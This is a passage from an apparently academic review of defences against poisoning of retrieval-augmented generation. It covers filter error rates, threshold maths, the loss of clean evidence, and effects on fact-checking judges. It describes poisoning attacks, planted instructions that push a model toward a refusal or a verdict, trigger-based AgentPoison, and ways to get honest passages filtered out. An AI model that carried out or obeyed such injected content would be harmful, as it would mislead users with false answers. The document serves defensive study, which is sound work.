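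### What published evaluations leave out

Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. In eight, they could verify that the poison contained the target question. In five others, the poison did not contain the question, but it differed from clean text in length or repeated itself. Two used poison built in some other way, and six gave too little information to tell. In an evaluation of D-SCAN, which looks for unusual attention patterns, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162. Counting words would have detected the poison with an AUROC of 0.999.

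A shortcut matters only if the filter can use it. The poisoned passages in ReliabilityRAG repeated their false text up to ten times, but its filter compares the answers drawn from each passage, so length alone is unlikely to have helped the filter. Repetition is more of a concern for a filter that measures attention.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations give no clean-removal rate for the threshold or rule in use. This strict count includes TrustRAG, although Zhou and colleagues report how many passages their first stage removes when there is no attack. Only one evaluation reports a ranking measure such as AUROC, so over-reliance on AUROC is a smaller problem in this literature than the title *Ranking Is Not Deciding* might suggest. A more common problem is reporting how many attacks fail but not how much clean text the filter discards.

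That omission can hide very poor filters. On the financial corpus, Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9% of the poison but removed 66.5% of clean passages. Across the four corpora, it removed an average of 24.4% of clean passages, compared with 9.8% for RAGuard and 5.7% for RAGDefender.

They propose six rules for future evaluations:

- Report containment and length overlap for the poison exactly as the attack inserts it.
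- Remove at least two shortcuts, one at a time, and report the changes that made no difference. Any padding should include a meaningless version.
- Give the miss rate and the clean-removal rate at the threshold in use, alongside the AUROC. If the filter outputs probabilities, also report how accurate they are at the actual share of poison.
- Report how many different score values the filter produces.
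- Compare filters at the same clean-removal rate, or over a stated range of costs. A filter that misses nothing but removes over half the clean passages doesn't count as a detector.
- For an attack that evades a filter, check that the retriever still returns the passage and that the false claim is still in it.

The rule about score values deals with tests that are too easy. If every poisoned passage scores close to 1 and every clean one close to 0, then thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all give the same decisions, and the test can't show which is best. Kumar and Sahaym compared three threshold rules on 26 combinations of corpus and attack, and in 12 of them the rules agreed on every candidate. In 2 of those 12, two of the rules use the same threshold, so those two had to agree with each other.

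### Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

An operator can derive a threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a passage is poisoned, and let ρ be the cost of keeping a poisoned passage divided by the cost of removing a clean one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of ρp, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is the cheaper choice when

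p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ).

If removing a clean passage and missing a poisoned one are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a poisoned passage is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The formula works only if p is right for the queries the system receives. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on data in which 34.3% of candidates were poisoned. Suppose it gives a passage a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Before the scorer looked at the passage, the odds were 0.343/0.657, or about 0.52, so the evidence multiplied them by about 17. If only five candidates in 10,000 are poisoned, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.0086, or a probability of just under 1%.

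The rarity of attacks also changes what the error rates mean. Suppose a system handles 1,000 queries and retrieves ten passages for each. An attacker has planted five passages for one query, so 5 of the 10,000 candidates are poisoned and 9,995 are clean. The filter's miss rate and clean-removal rate are both 5%. The table compares this with a typical experiment, in which every query is under attack and half the candidates are poisoned:

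| | Every query attacked | One query in 1,000 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned candidates | 5,000 | 5 |
| Clean candidates | 5,000 | 9,995 |
| Poisoned passages removed | 4,750 | about 5 |
| Clean passages removed | 250 | about 500 |
| Poisoned share of removed passages | 95% | 0.9% |

The filter has the same AUROC and the same two error rates in both columns. But in the right-hand column, about 99 of every 100 passages it removes are clean. If its errors are independent, about 40% of queries lose at least one clean passage.

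The filter removes about 105 clean passages for each poisoned one, so it is worthwhile only if missing a poisoned passage is more than 105 times as harmful as losing a clean one. At a ratio of 20, the total harm would be 100 units without the filter and about 505 with it. For a system that gives medical advice, a ratio well above 105 may be reasonable. The calculation treats every clean passage as equally valuable, though losing one of several passages that give the same answer may do no harm.

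To remove no more clean passages than poisoned ones, the filter would have to remove at most about one in 2,100 clean passages. Operators can't set a threshold that precisely from a small calibration sample. Most of Kumar and Sahaym's fitted thresholds came from at most 200 clean passages, where the 99th percentile is the second-highest score. Operators also rarely know how common attacks are, and attackers can change that at any time.

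### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers more attacks and measures their effect on the final answers. It tests 13 attacks and seven defences on five question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. Each type of attack has 100 target questions, and the reader, GPT-4o-mini, receives five passages.

Only two of the seven defences are pure detection filters: a perplexity filter and one that checks the length of each passage's embedding. TrustRAG combines removal with the model's own knowledge, and the other four change the prompt or the way the system produces its answer. These are some of the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

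| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | Embedding length | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 88% | 89% | 89% | 4% |
| Planted instruction | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| Optimised blocker document | 59% | 63% | 63% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The two detection filters had almost no effect. However, the benchmark's conclusion that current detection methods are inadequate is based on these two weak examples, and the benchmark did not include RAGuard, RAGDefender or the attention filter.

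The blocker row is surprising because Shafran and colleagues' blockers had a far higher perplexity than clean text. The benchmark's threshold may have been too high for this corpus, and its blockers may also have been more readable. The perplexity filter did better on the other datasets, cutting the blockers' success rate from 69% to 51% on HotpotQA and from 35% to 18% on MS-MARCO. Results were similar for AgentPoison, an attack that makes the system refuse questions containing a trigger phrase. With the filter, its success rate stayed at 100% on Natural Questions but fell to 57% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO.

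TrustRAG did far better against the attacks, but the benchmark also suggests that it lowers accuracy when no poison is retrieved. In the Phantom attack, the retriever returned none of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, so those results resemble a test without an attack. The undefended system answered 99% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and 97% on HotpotQA, compared with 82% and 59% with TrustRAG. The drop may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose questions that the undefended system did not refuse to answer. Some of it may also come from TrustRAG's rewriting of the passages rather than from removal.

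The expanded datasets contain many more passages with the correct answer, which makes poison less effective even without a defence. On the medium-sized expansion of Natural Questions, 12 of the 13 attacks succeeded at most 16% of the time, while the reworded version of CorruptRAG succeeded 50% of the time. TrustRAG raised accuracy under 12 of the 13 attacks on the original dataset, but under only three on the expanded one, where it lowered accuracy under the other ten. Against planted instructions to refuse, for example, it reduced the attack success rate from 3% to 1% but lowered accuracy from 97% to 76%.

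## What removal does to the remaining context

TrustRAG reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on the expanded Natural Questions but also lowered accuracy. Removing passages can have both effects even without TrustRAG's rewriting. The model receives fewer passages, sometimes none. Removal may eliminate the only passage containing the answer or shift the balance between competing answers. It also shortens the prompt and changes the positions of the remaining passages.

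### The poisoned share after filtering

Suppose p of the candidates are poisoned and c are clean. A filter with miss rate m lets through pm poisoned passages on average, and with clean-removal rate f it keeps c(1 − f) clean ones. The poisoned share of the remaining context is then

share = pm / (pm + c(1 − f)).

The effect of the filter is easier to see in the ratio of poisoned to clean passages, which is

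(p / c) × m / (1 − f).

The filter multiplies the original ratio of poisoned to clean passages by m / (1 − f), so the poisoned share falls only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the poison than of the clean text (m < 1 − f). A filter that drops 30% of all passages at random has m = 0.7 and 1 − f = 0.7, so on average it leaves the share unchanged. If m exceeds 1 − f, the filter increases the poisoned share.

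Kumar and Sahaym measured such a case. On the financial corpus, their version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter missed 96.1% of the poison and removed 53.2% of the clean passages. If it had those error rates on five poisoned and five clean candidates, it would leave 4.8 poisoned and 2.3 clean passages on average, and the poisoned share would rise from 50% to 67%. The table applies some of their other measured rates to the same five-and-five mix:

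| Filter and corpus | Miss rate | Clean-removal rate | Clean passages left, of five | Poisoned share, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction filter, financial | 96.1% | 53.2% | 2.3 | 67% |
| Contradiction filter, legal | 79.3% | 50.7% | 2.5 | 62% |
| DRS, Natural Questions | 85.4% | 15.4% | 4.2 | 50% |
| RAGDefender, medical, poison padded with clean sentences | 40.5% | 59.9% | 2.0 | 50% |
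| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues), Natural Questions | 19.1% | 6.5% | 4.7 | 17% |
| TrustRAG stage one, financial | 0.9% | 66.5% | 1.7 | 3% |

When poisoned passages were as long as clean ones, RAGDefender removed about 60% of each, so the poisoned share of the context stayed about the same. TrustRAG's first stage leaves the lowest poisoned share in the table, but also the fewest clean passages.

These shares are illustrations. The real mix of candidates varied between tests, and filters that compare passages with one another have different error rates on different mixes. The contradiction filter also seems to compare the passages themselves, whereas the original, ReliabilityRAG, compares the answers a reader draws from them, so the filter's figures may be unfair to ReliabilityRAG.

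The formula also uses averages over many queries, which can hide what happens on a single query. For example, with one poisoned passage among nine clean ones and both error rates at 20%, the formula gives a fall in the poisoned share from 10% to 2.7%. But on any one query, the filter either removes the poisoned passage or misses it. In the one query in five where it misses, about seven clean passages remain instead of nine, so the poisoned share is 12%, slightly higher than the 10% it would have been without a filter.

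### Losing the passage with the answer

A lower poisoned share doesn't guarantee a better context. Change the bridge example so that C1 is the only clean passage that gives 1932, and set the threshold at 0.65. The filter drops P1, P2, P3 and C1. It has missed two of the five poisoned passages and removed one of the five clean ones, so

share = (5 × 0.4) / (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8) = 2/6.

The share of poisoned passages has fallen from a half to a third, but the context no longer includes the correct year. It contained 1947 five times and 1932 once before filtering, and now contains 1947 twice and no other date. The four remaining clean passages cover other subjects, such as the bridge's length and traffic, so none contradicts the false year.

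For a question with a short factual answer, the formula is more useful when it counts only passages that give an answer. Let a be the number of clean passages with the right answer and f_a the rate at which the filter removes them. If every poisoned passage gives the false answer, the poisoned share of the passages that give an answer is then pm / (pm + a(1 − f_a)). In the example, this share rises from 5/6 to 1.

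The ordinary clean-removal rate, f, only loosely limits f_a. Suppose each query has ten clean candidates, one of which contains the answer, and f is 5%. The filter then removes half a clean passage per query on average. If the only clean passage it ever removed was the one with the answer, it would remove that passage on half of all queries. In a milder case, it could remove the answer passage 30% of the time and each of the others about 2% of the time, and the average would still be about 5%. Filters that react to a passage's closeness to the question or its influence on the answer are likely to have some bias of this kind, since the best evidence has both.

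If the filter's errors are independent, having the answer in several passages makes losing it much less likely. With f_a at 20%, the filter removes every passage containing the answer on 20% of queries when there is one such passage, 4% when there are two, and 0.8% when there are three. This is why Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two benign passages support the right answer.

They also argue that dropping a few benign passages from a mostly benign set rarely affects the answer, but their own figures suggest that it matters more. They ran the attention filter on clean passages from three datasets, one of them a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, with Mistral-7B and Llama 2 as readers. The filter could remove at most one passage in ten, and it removed one on 9% to 36% of queries, or 24% on average. Over the six combinations of reader and dataset, it removed a passage on about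 142 of 600 queries, and the number of correct answers fell by 31.

If the whole loss came from the removals rather than the new passage order, roughly one in five of the affected queries went from right to wrong because one passage out of ten was missing. On the multiple-choice questions the figure is over 40%, but it is based on only twenty affected queries.

The cost of a removal depends on what the other passages contain. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three kinds of clean retrieval, all with ten candidates per query:

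| Clean passages | Near-copies removed per query | Removed as a suspicious group, per query | Clean-removal rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 0.34 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 2.22 | 0.50 | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 0.00 | 3.56 | 35.6% | 72% |

In the second row, the filter removed more than a quarter of the clean passages without lowering accuracy, because it kept the highest-ranked copy of each text. In the third row it removed only a little more, but accuracy was 18 points lower, a gap that the clean-removal rate alone would not have predicted. Paraphrases are too different to count as copies but similar enough to form a group, and deleting the group can remove every statement of the right answer.

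Even deleting copies can change which answer has the majority. Suppose five genuine passages give the date as 1932 and three poisoned passages give it as 1947. Four of the genuine passages are copies of one agency report, while the poisoned passages are each worded differently. The genuine date leads five to three until the filter deletes the extra copies, and then it trails two to three. Two is the fairer count of independent sources for 1932, but the poisoned passages still count as three because nothing in their text shows that they have a single author.

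Dissenting expert opinions and reports from the only witness to an event are as likely to be filtered out as the corrections and one-off facts already discussed. Without them, the remaining passages may agree more closely than the sources did, and readers have no sign that anyone disagreed.

### How many queries lose a passage

The earlier figure of about 40% of queries losing a clean passage, for ten candidates and f = 5%, comes from

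1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40,

which assumes that the filter makes each error independently of the others. The average loss is half a passage per query however the errors fall, but the share of queries affected can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the filter removes all ten passages whenever it removes any, and 50% if it never removes more than one.

A filter's errors on passages retrieved for the same query are unlikely to be independent, because the passages share a subject and often a style. If a user asks for train times, most of the candidates may be tables, and a perplexity filter that drops one table will tend to drop the others. A rare technical term in the question can also make every relevant passage look odd to the filter. Errors are further linked in filters that compare passages, because their decision on each passage depends on the others.

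On ordinary clean retrieval, GuardRAG removed an average of 0.80 passages per query as part of a suspicious group. Independent errors at that rate would affect about 57% of queries. But a group has at least three members, so at most 27% of queries can have lost passages this way, and each of those lost at least three. The attention filter removes at most one passage per query, so each removal affects a different query. It removed only 2.4% of clean passages but affected 24% of queries.

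An operator needs to know how lost passages are distributed across queries, as well as the average number lost per query. Losing one passage on each of three queries may do no harm, while losing three on the same query may remove everything that answers it.

### Order and length

When a filter removes a passage, the passages below it move up. This can change the answer even if the removed passage was irrelevant, because reading models give different weight to different positions in the prompt. In the ReliabilityRAG experiments without a filter, a false passage did more damage in last place with Mistral-7B but in first place with GPT-4o-mini. If a filter drops the last of ten passages, the ninth becomes the last, so a poisoned passage there could gain or lose influence depending on the model.

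Choudhary and colleagues found a slight tendency for passages to receive more attention near the end of the prompt, closest to where the model writes its answer. Their filter sorts the passages for this reason. The published algorithm passes on the remaining passages in sorted order, so the model may receive them in a different order even when the filter removes nothing. Sorting the passages without removing any would show how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from the order.

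Length matters partly because the poisoned share is a percentage of passages, not words. In Kumar and Sahaym's version of Natural Questions, the median PoisonedRAG passage has 36 words, including the question, and the median clean one has 81, so five poisoned passages among ten would make up about 31% of the words. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, the PoisonedRAG passages were about twice as long as the clean ones because each repeated its false text, so one poisoned passage in ten made up about 18% of the text. Removing the same number of passages can therefore leave prompts of very different lengths, and the reader's behaviour may depend on the amount of text as well as the number of passages.

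### Empty contexts

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG and RAGDefender code at its default settings on the top five passages from the Contriever retriever. Each of the five passages planted per query began with the question. TrustRAG's first stage left an empty context on 84 of 100 Natural Questions queries.

TrustRAG was right to empty most of those contexts. On 86 of the 100 queries, all five retrieved passages were poisoned, so oracle removal would have left nothing. Only 21 clean passages reached the filter across all the queries, and TrustRAG removed two of them.

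Kumar and Sahaym report removal rates and the amount of poison left, from which the rest of this table follows. Each cell gives the average number of poisoned passages per query and then of clean ones:

| | Retrieved | After TrustRAG stage one | After RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison with the question | 4.79 and 0.21 | 0.05 and 0.19 | 1.37 and 0.16 |
| Poison without the question | 2.40 and 2.60 | 0.36 and 2.40 | 0.97 and 1.96 |

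In the first row, RAGDefender removed 71% of the poison, but the poisoned share of the retrieved passages fell only from 96% to about 90% because there was so little clean text among them. In the second row, where the attack got fewer of its passages retrieved, RAGDefender removed less of the poison, 60%, but improved the context more, reducing the poisoned share from 48% to 33%.

Whether a reader with an empty context answers from memory or declines to answer depends on the prompt and the model. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters on simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models knew, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. For example, a model asked for the capital of France and given a sentence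 about Canada should answer Paris and say that the answer came from its own knowledge. Three of the models responded correctly to irrelevant documents on at least 92% of facts. The fourth, OLMo-3-7B, did so on only about 82%, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer.

The same models usually answered "Tokyo" when the document said the capital of France was Tokyo. With that prompt, a single surviving false passage is worse than no passage, at least for questions the model can answer correctly without one. The model can't reliably answer a question about last week's news without a passage.

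Afendulev and colleagues mainly studied how models report the source of an answer. When they inserted a document with the right answer after a model had answered from memory, the model still reported every time that it had used its own knowledge. An operator could ask for such a report to find out when a filtered system is answering without evidence. But the experiments covered short dialogues, and the researchers kept only the runs with the expected answer and report. They don't claim that these reports are accurate in general.

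The damage from removal may also not show up in accuracy if the model has memorized the answers. A system built on Llama 3.1 8B could lose its entire context on TrustRAG's Natural Questions targets and still answer about 70% of them correctly.

Declining to answer would often be better, but models don't do it reliably. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text holds enough information to answer them. When it didn't, the models still answered a large portion of the questions correctly, but they answered many others wrongly instead of abstaining. They also abstained less with retrieved text than without any. The paper suggests that having any context at all may make a model more confident. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may abstain more readily.

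If the pattern still holds, a context that has lost its answer but kept several passages on the subject may be more dangerous than an empty one. An empty context is also easy to detect, because software can count the passages and return a fixed message when there are none. Detecting that four fluent passages about a bridge omit its opening year takes another model call.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests a case very close to the bridge example after filtering. The model always gets five passages. In the misleading condition, the researchers replace the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one, then shuffle that passage among four related passages that lack the answer. In another condition, three passages contain the answer and two don't. The model must explicitly choose "answer" or "abstain" and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Abstaining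 is the only right choice in the misleading condition because the true answer is nowhere in the context.

Instructing small models to abstain did not work in that condition. The finding covers models used without further training, and large ones may do better. It still counts against the common hope that the reader model will catch poisoned passages the filter misses. A filter that removes the last true passage also removes the contradiction that might have helped the reader model detect the poisoned ones.

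### Honest passages as the target

The loss of clean passages can be a side effect of filtering, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. Kumar and Sahaym list it among the attacker's possible goals, along with damaging the reputation of honest sources. Someone who wants to keep a product recall out of a system's answers would only need to make the filter drop the recall notice, not plant a false claim about the product.

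How an attacker gets an honest passage removed depends on the filter. Against a contradiction filter, the attacker can plant enough disagreeing passages to put the honest one in the minority. Against a clustering filter, the attacker could publish several paraphrases of the honest passage, so that the original becomes part of a suspiciously tight cluster. This could work even if every planted sentence is true. In GuardRAG's paraphrase test, accuracy fell with no false passage in the context, which shows that the mechanism works. Jiao and colleagues ran it as a test of clean retrieval, so it does not show how easily an outsider could get such paraphrases retrieved.

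An attack can also raise the clean-removal rate as a side effect. Kumar and Sahaym ran the other filters on poison that an attacker had tuned to evade their own scorer. TrustRAG's first stage still caught 93% of the poison, but its clean-removal rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7%. RAGDefender's rose from 4.0% to 23.9%, and it missed 36.8% of the poison, up from none. This is probably because the altered poison no longer formed the tightest group, so the filters deleted clean passages that did. The starting figures for some filters don't match those in the main tests, so the size of these changes is less certain than their direction.

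A clean-removal rate measured on an unattacked system would understate this cost.

### Retrieving more and removing less

The simplest remedy is to retrieve more candidates than the reader needs. Jiao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B as the reader and three poisoned passages in each retrieved set:

| | Five candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22% correct, 76% ASR | 26% correct, 74% ASR |
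| GuardRAG's filtering | 60% correct, 8% ASR | 86% correct, 3% ASR |

When the system retrieved five candidate passages, the filter removed 98% of the poisoned passages and 5% of the clean ones, which left about two clean passages. When it retrieved ten, nearly seven clean passages remained. Accuracy was 26 points higher with ten candidates than with five, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only five points lower, so most of the gain probably came from the extra evidence. Without the filter, retrieving more passages had little effect. The gain may be unusually large on HotpotQA, because its questions need facts from more than one passage and two passages will often be too few.

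Kumar and Sahaym's runs of the released code showed a similar pattern. When they gave RAGDefender the five clean passages from an unpoisoned search along with the five poisoned ones, about 11% of the passages it kept were poisoned, compared with 90% when they gave it only the top five. TrustRAG kept an average of 4.4 clean passages instead of 0.19.

The number of candidates has to grow with the attack. If the filter catches all p poisoned passages and the operator wants five clean ones to survive on average, the number to retrieve is

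K = p + 5 / (1 − f).

With five planted passages and f = 20%, the operator needs to retrieve about 12 passages. With fifteen planted passages, the operator needs about 22. But the operator doesn't know how many passages an attacker has planted, and candidates further down the list tend to be less relevant. Retrieving more also can't recover a passage that the filter would drop at any depth.

With refilling, the system starts with a small set, removes suspect passages, and fetches the next ones on the list until it has enough. This saves work on the many queries that nobody has attacked. However, the replacements need screening too, and if the filter compares passages with each other, each new one can change whether the earlier ones are flagged. If an attacker has planted fifteen passages and the system retrieves ten at a time, the first refill may bring in five more poisoned ones. The operator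 has to limit the number of rounds and decide what the system should do when it reaches that limit.

Another approach is to remove a passage only when two tests both flag it, as the first stage of *SeCon-RAG* does. Suppose each test misses 20% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, and the two make their errors independently. Requiring both flags reduces the share of clean passages removed to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but raises the share of poisoned passages missed to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Removing a passage on either flag swaps these figures, missing 4% of poisoned passages and removing 36% of clean ones. With five poisoned and five clean candidates, requiring both flags leaves a context that is 27% poisoned on average, while acting on either leaves one that is 6% poisoned. Which rule is better depends on whether missing evidence or false evidence does more harm.

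A system can also keep a suspect passage but give it less influence. In the altered bridge example, suppose each flagged passage counts a quarter as much as an ordinary one. The poison then has a weight of 2 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.75, and the clean text has 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The poisoned share is 39%, slightly higher than the 33% after outright removal, but C1, which gives 1932, stays in the context. Its weight is only 0.25, against 2.75 for 1947. Language models have no setting that weights a passage this precisely. ReliabilityRAG approximates such weighting for long lists by sampling higher-ranked passages more often, and a prompt could label a passage as doubtful.

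In Kumar and Sahaym's design, the filter needs a higher probability of poison to drop a passage from a source with a good record. With the cost ratio of 20 used earlier, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 16.7% for the most trusted sources and falls to 0.25% for the least trusted. This could protect a lone correction from a reliable publisher. Their tests can't show how well it works, because the source labels in their data identified the poison perfectly.

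Attackers can also exploit the trust a source has built up. In a simulation, reviewers had to confirm 19 poisoned passages from a source with a spotless record before its trust fell back to neutral. An honest source's rating would eventually fall below neutral if reviewers wrongly marked more than about 11.5% of its passages as poisoned.

The last option is to send doubtful passages to a person. Take p and ρ as in the earlier cost formula, where p is the probability that a passage is poisoned and ρ the relative cost of keeping poison. If a review costs c_A times as much as removing a clean passage, and the reviewer is always right, review is cheapest when

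c_A / ρ < p < 1 − c_A.

With ρ = 20 and c_A = 0.2, the system keeps passages with a probability of being poisoned below 1%, removes those above 80%, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simpler rule would remove everything above 4.8%, including many clean passages that a reviewer could keep.

Kumar and Sahaym include human review of doubtful passages in their design but do not use it in their main results, and no human reviewers took part. Reviewing a passage while a user waits for an answer would be hard, so the system would still need to make a temporary decision about it. The workload could also be large. If 5% of candidates fell in the doubtful range, 1,000 queries with ten candidates each would produce 500 reviews, nearly all of them of clean passages. Review is more practical for a small corpus, where one decision about a passage applies to every later query that retrieves it.

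## Judges and fact-checkers that read filtered evidence

A model that judges a claim has to weigh the evidence on both sides, including passages that contradict the others, whereas a model that answers a question can rely on one good passage and ignore the rest. A judge can also legitimately return "not enough evidence", but question-answering tests often count a refusal as a failure. A filter that removes passages until the rest agree may therefore determine the verdict before the judge reads the evidence.

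### One claim and three passages

Take the claim "The bridge opened in 1932". The search returns three passages. A newspaper article (A) and a travel guide (B) both give 1932, while the builder's records (C) give 1933. The judge can choose between four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. Suppose it takes every passage at face value and uses nothing from memory. Its verdict then depends on what the filter removes:

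| Passages removed | Passages left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Conflicting evidence |
| A | B, C | Conflicting evidence |
| B | A, C | Conflicting evidence |
| C | A, B | Supported |
| A and B | C | Refuted |
| A and C | B | Supported |
| B and C | A | Supported |
| A, B and C | None | Not enough evidence |

If all three passages are genuine, removing any one gives a clean-removal rate of one in three. Removing A or B leaves the verdict unchanged, but removing C changes it to "supported", even though the judge reads no false statement about what its sources contain.

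A contradiction filter like ReliabilityRAG would keep A and B, because they agree and outnumber C. The judge would then return "supported" regardless of which passages were poisoned. That verdict is right if C is the only poisoned passage. If A and B are both poisoned, the right verdict is "refuted". If only A is poisoned, or nothing is, the right verdict is "conflicting evidence". A clustering filter that removed A and B for being too similar would lead the judge to return "refuted" in all four cases, which is also right in only one. A better judge couldn't correct these errors, because it would see only the passages the filter kept.

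Many fact-checkers have no label for conflicting evidence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) found that most systems use either two labels (true and false) or three (supported, refuted and not enough information). With three labels, the judge has to fit a real disagreement into one of them, and someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the sources disagreed.

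The survey covers attacks that add evidence and attacks that remove it. In one experiment with fabricated articles, claims whose correct label was "not enough information" were especially vulnerable, even though they had about as much fake evidence as refuted claims. This may be because there was no genuine evidence to contradict the fake. Another attack deletes sentences or phrases from the evidence for supported and refuted claims, which makes it harder for a model to tell whether the evidence is sufficient. A filter that removes a genuine passage has a similar effect.

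### What a judge misses without its source

Some evidence judges check another model's answer against the passages it was based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much such a judge depends on those passages. The study used seven public datasets and changed the material the judge received while keeping its model and instructions fixed.

In one example, the question was what people typically pay to build a second storey onto a house. The search returned three passages, but the system replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages too, the same judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer is cautious and well written, so the error can't be detected from its text alone.

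On RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers in which people had marked the errors, the judge found 65% of the marked errors without the source and 91% with it. These figures depend on a small language model's decisions about whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a rule based on quoted words, the rates were 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge got credit for quoting a lot of text even when it had not identified the problem.

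Another dataset avoids this difficulty by supplying a label for each claim. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

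When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A perfect filter could recover roughly that much by removing the ten documents. If it also removed the source, the share would fall by about 26 points on RAGTruth, by the more generous measure.

A wrong document can do more harm than an irrelevant one among many. When the judge was given a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. If a filter removes the source and leaves a misleading passage on the same subject, the judge may reject good answers. An attack success rate for false answers would not show this.

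With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge kept 98% of the error detection it had with the full source. A filter could therefore safely remove much of the text if it kept the part closest to the claims under review. But filters that flag text for its closeness or influence may be especially likely to remove that part.

The loss can spread to a system's answers if the system revises them using the judge's feedback. In a test on following instructions, the answers initially met 84% of the constraints. After one round of feedback from a judge that had been given neither the instructions nor the constraints, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. That judge had less information than most deployed judges, but question-answering systems also got worse when the judge was given the question and lacked only the source.

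The researchers wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and 32 of the 81 they could test met the numerical standard they had set. The measured effects are therefore more reliable than the theory behind them, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. The researchers also chose what to withhold themselves instead of testing a poisoning filter, whose errors depend on the wording of the passages and may affect some kinds of evidence more than others.

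### An incomplete record beside the full texts

A judge can also make mistakes when it still has the evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied judges that check whether a cited document is still in force. They used 48 replacements among the RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the faulty answer cited a document that a newer one had already replaced.

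The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence that announced the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some tests, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half the links from this record, so that it listed 24 of the replaced documents as still in force. These are the numbers of faulty answers, out of those 24, that each judge caught for the right reason:

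| Judge | Both texts only | Both texts and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with more material. Most of the missed answers passed without being flagged, so an operator would have had no warning. The researchers repeated the test with a different random half of the links missing and found the same drop.

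Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help, even though the new wording was true. Presenting the line as an unverified note or warning that the record was incomplete helped more. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude then recovered most of the catches they had lost, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13. The judges that improved also raised more false alarms about older documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

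Shah and colleagues did not test a poisoning filter either. Their judges received a specific statement about the cited document, while a judge that reads filtered evidence is usually told nothing about what is missing. The closest parallel would be a system that tells its judge that the remaining passages have passed a security check. The judge might give that label too much weight, much as the judges in the study did with the record. An operator could instead tell the judge that the filter removed some passages and may have made mistakes. The RFC results suggest that such a warning could help some models but also cause more false alarms. Nobody has shown that it works for filtered evidence.

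### How verdicts change as poison replaces evidence

The effect of poison on verdicts is easiest to measure when the claims stay the same. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. Human annotators gave each claim one of six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. They labeled a claim uncertain when the evidence was insufficient or highly conflicting.

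Each judge receives three pieces of evidence per claim. The researchers replace none, one, two or all three with poison and check whether the judge still gives the exact label. They use four attacks. Two use a language model to write misleading text, and one of these follows the style of PoisonedRAG. The third changes decisive facts, such as a date or a drug dose, in genuine documents while keeping the original style and apparent source. The fourth inserts an instruction to give a particular verdict.

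They also tested four ways of reaching a verdict. The direct method makes a single judgment from all the evidence. RAFTS first builds arguments for and against the claim, SAFE checks separate facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. These are some of the accuracy figures with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model:

| Method and attack | No poison | One of three | Two of three | All three |
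|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, altered documents | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| RAFTS, altered documents | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
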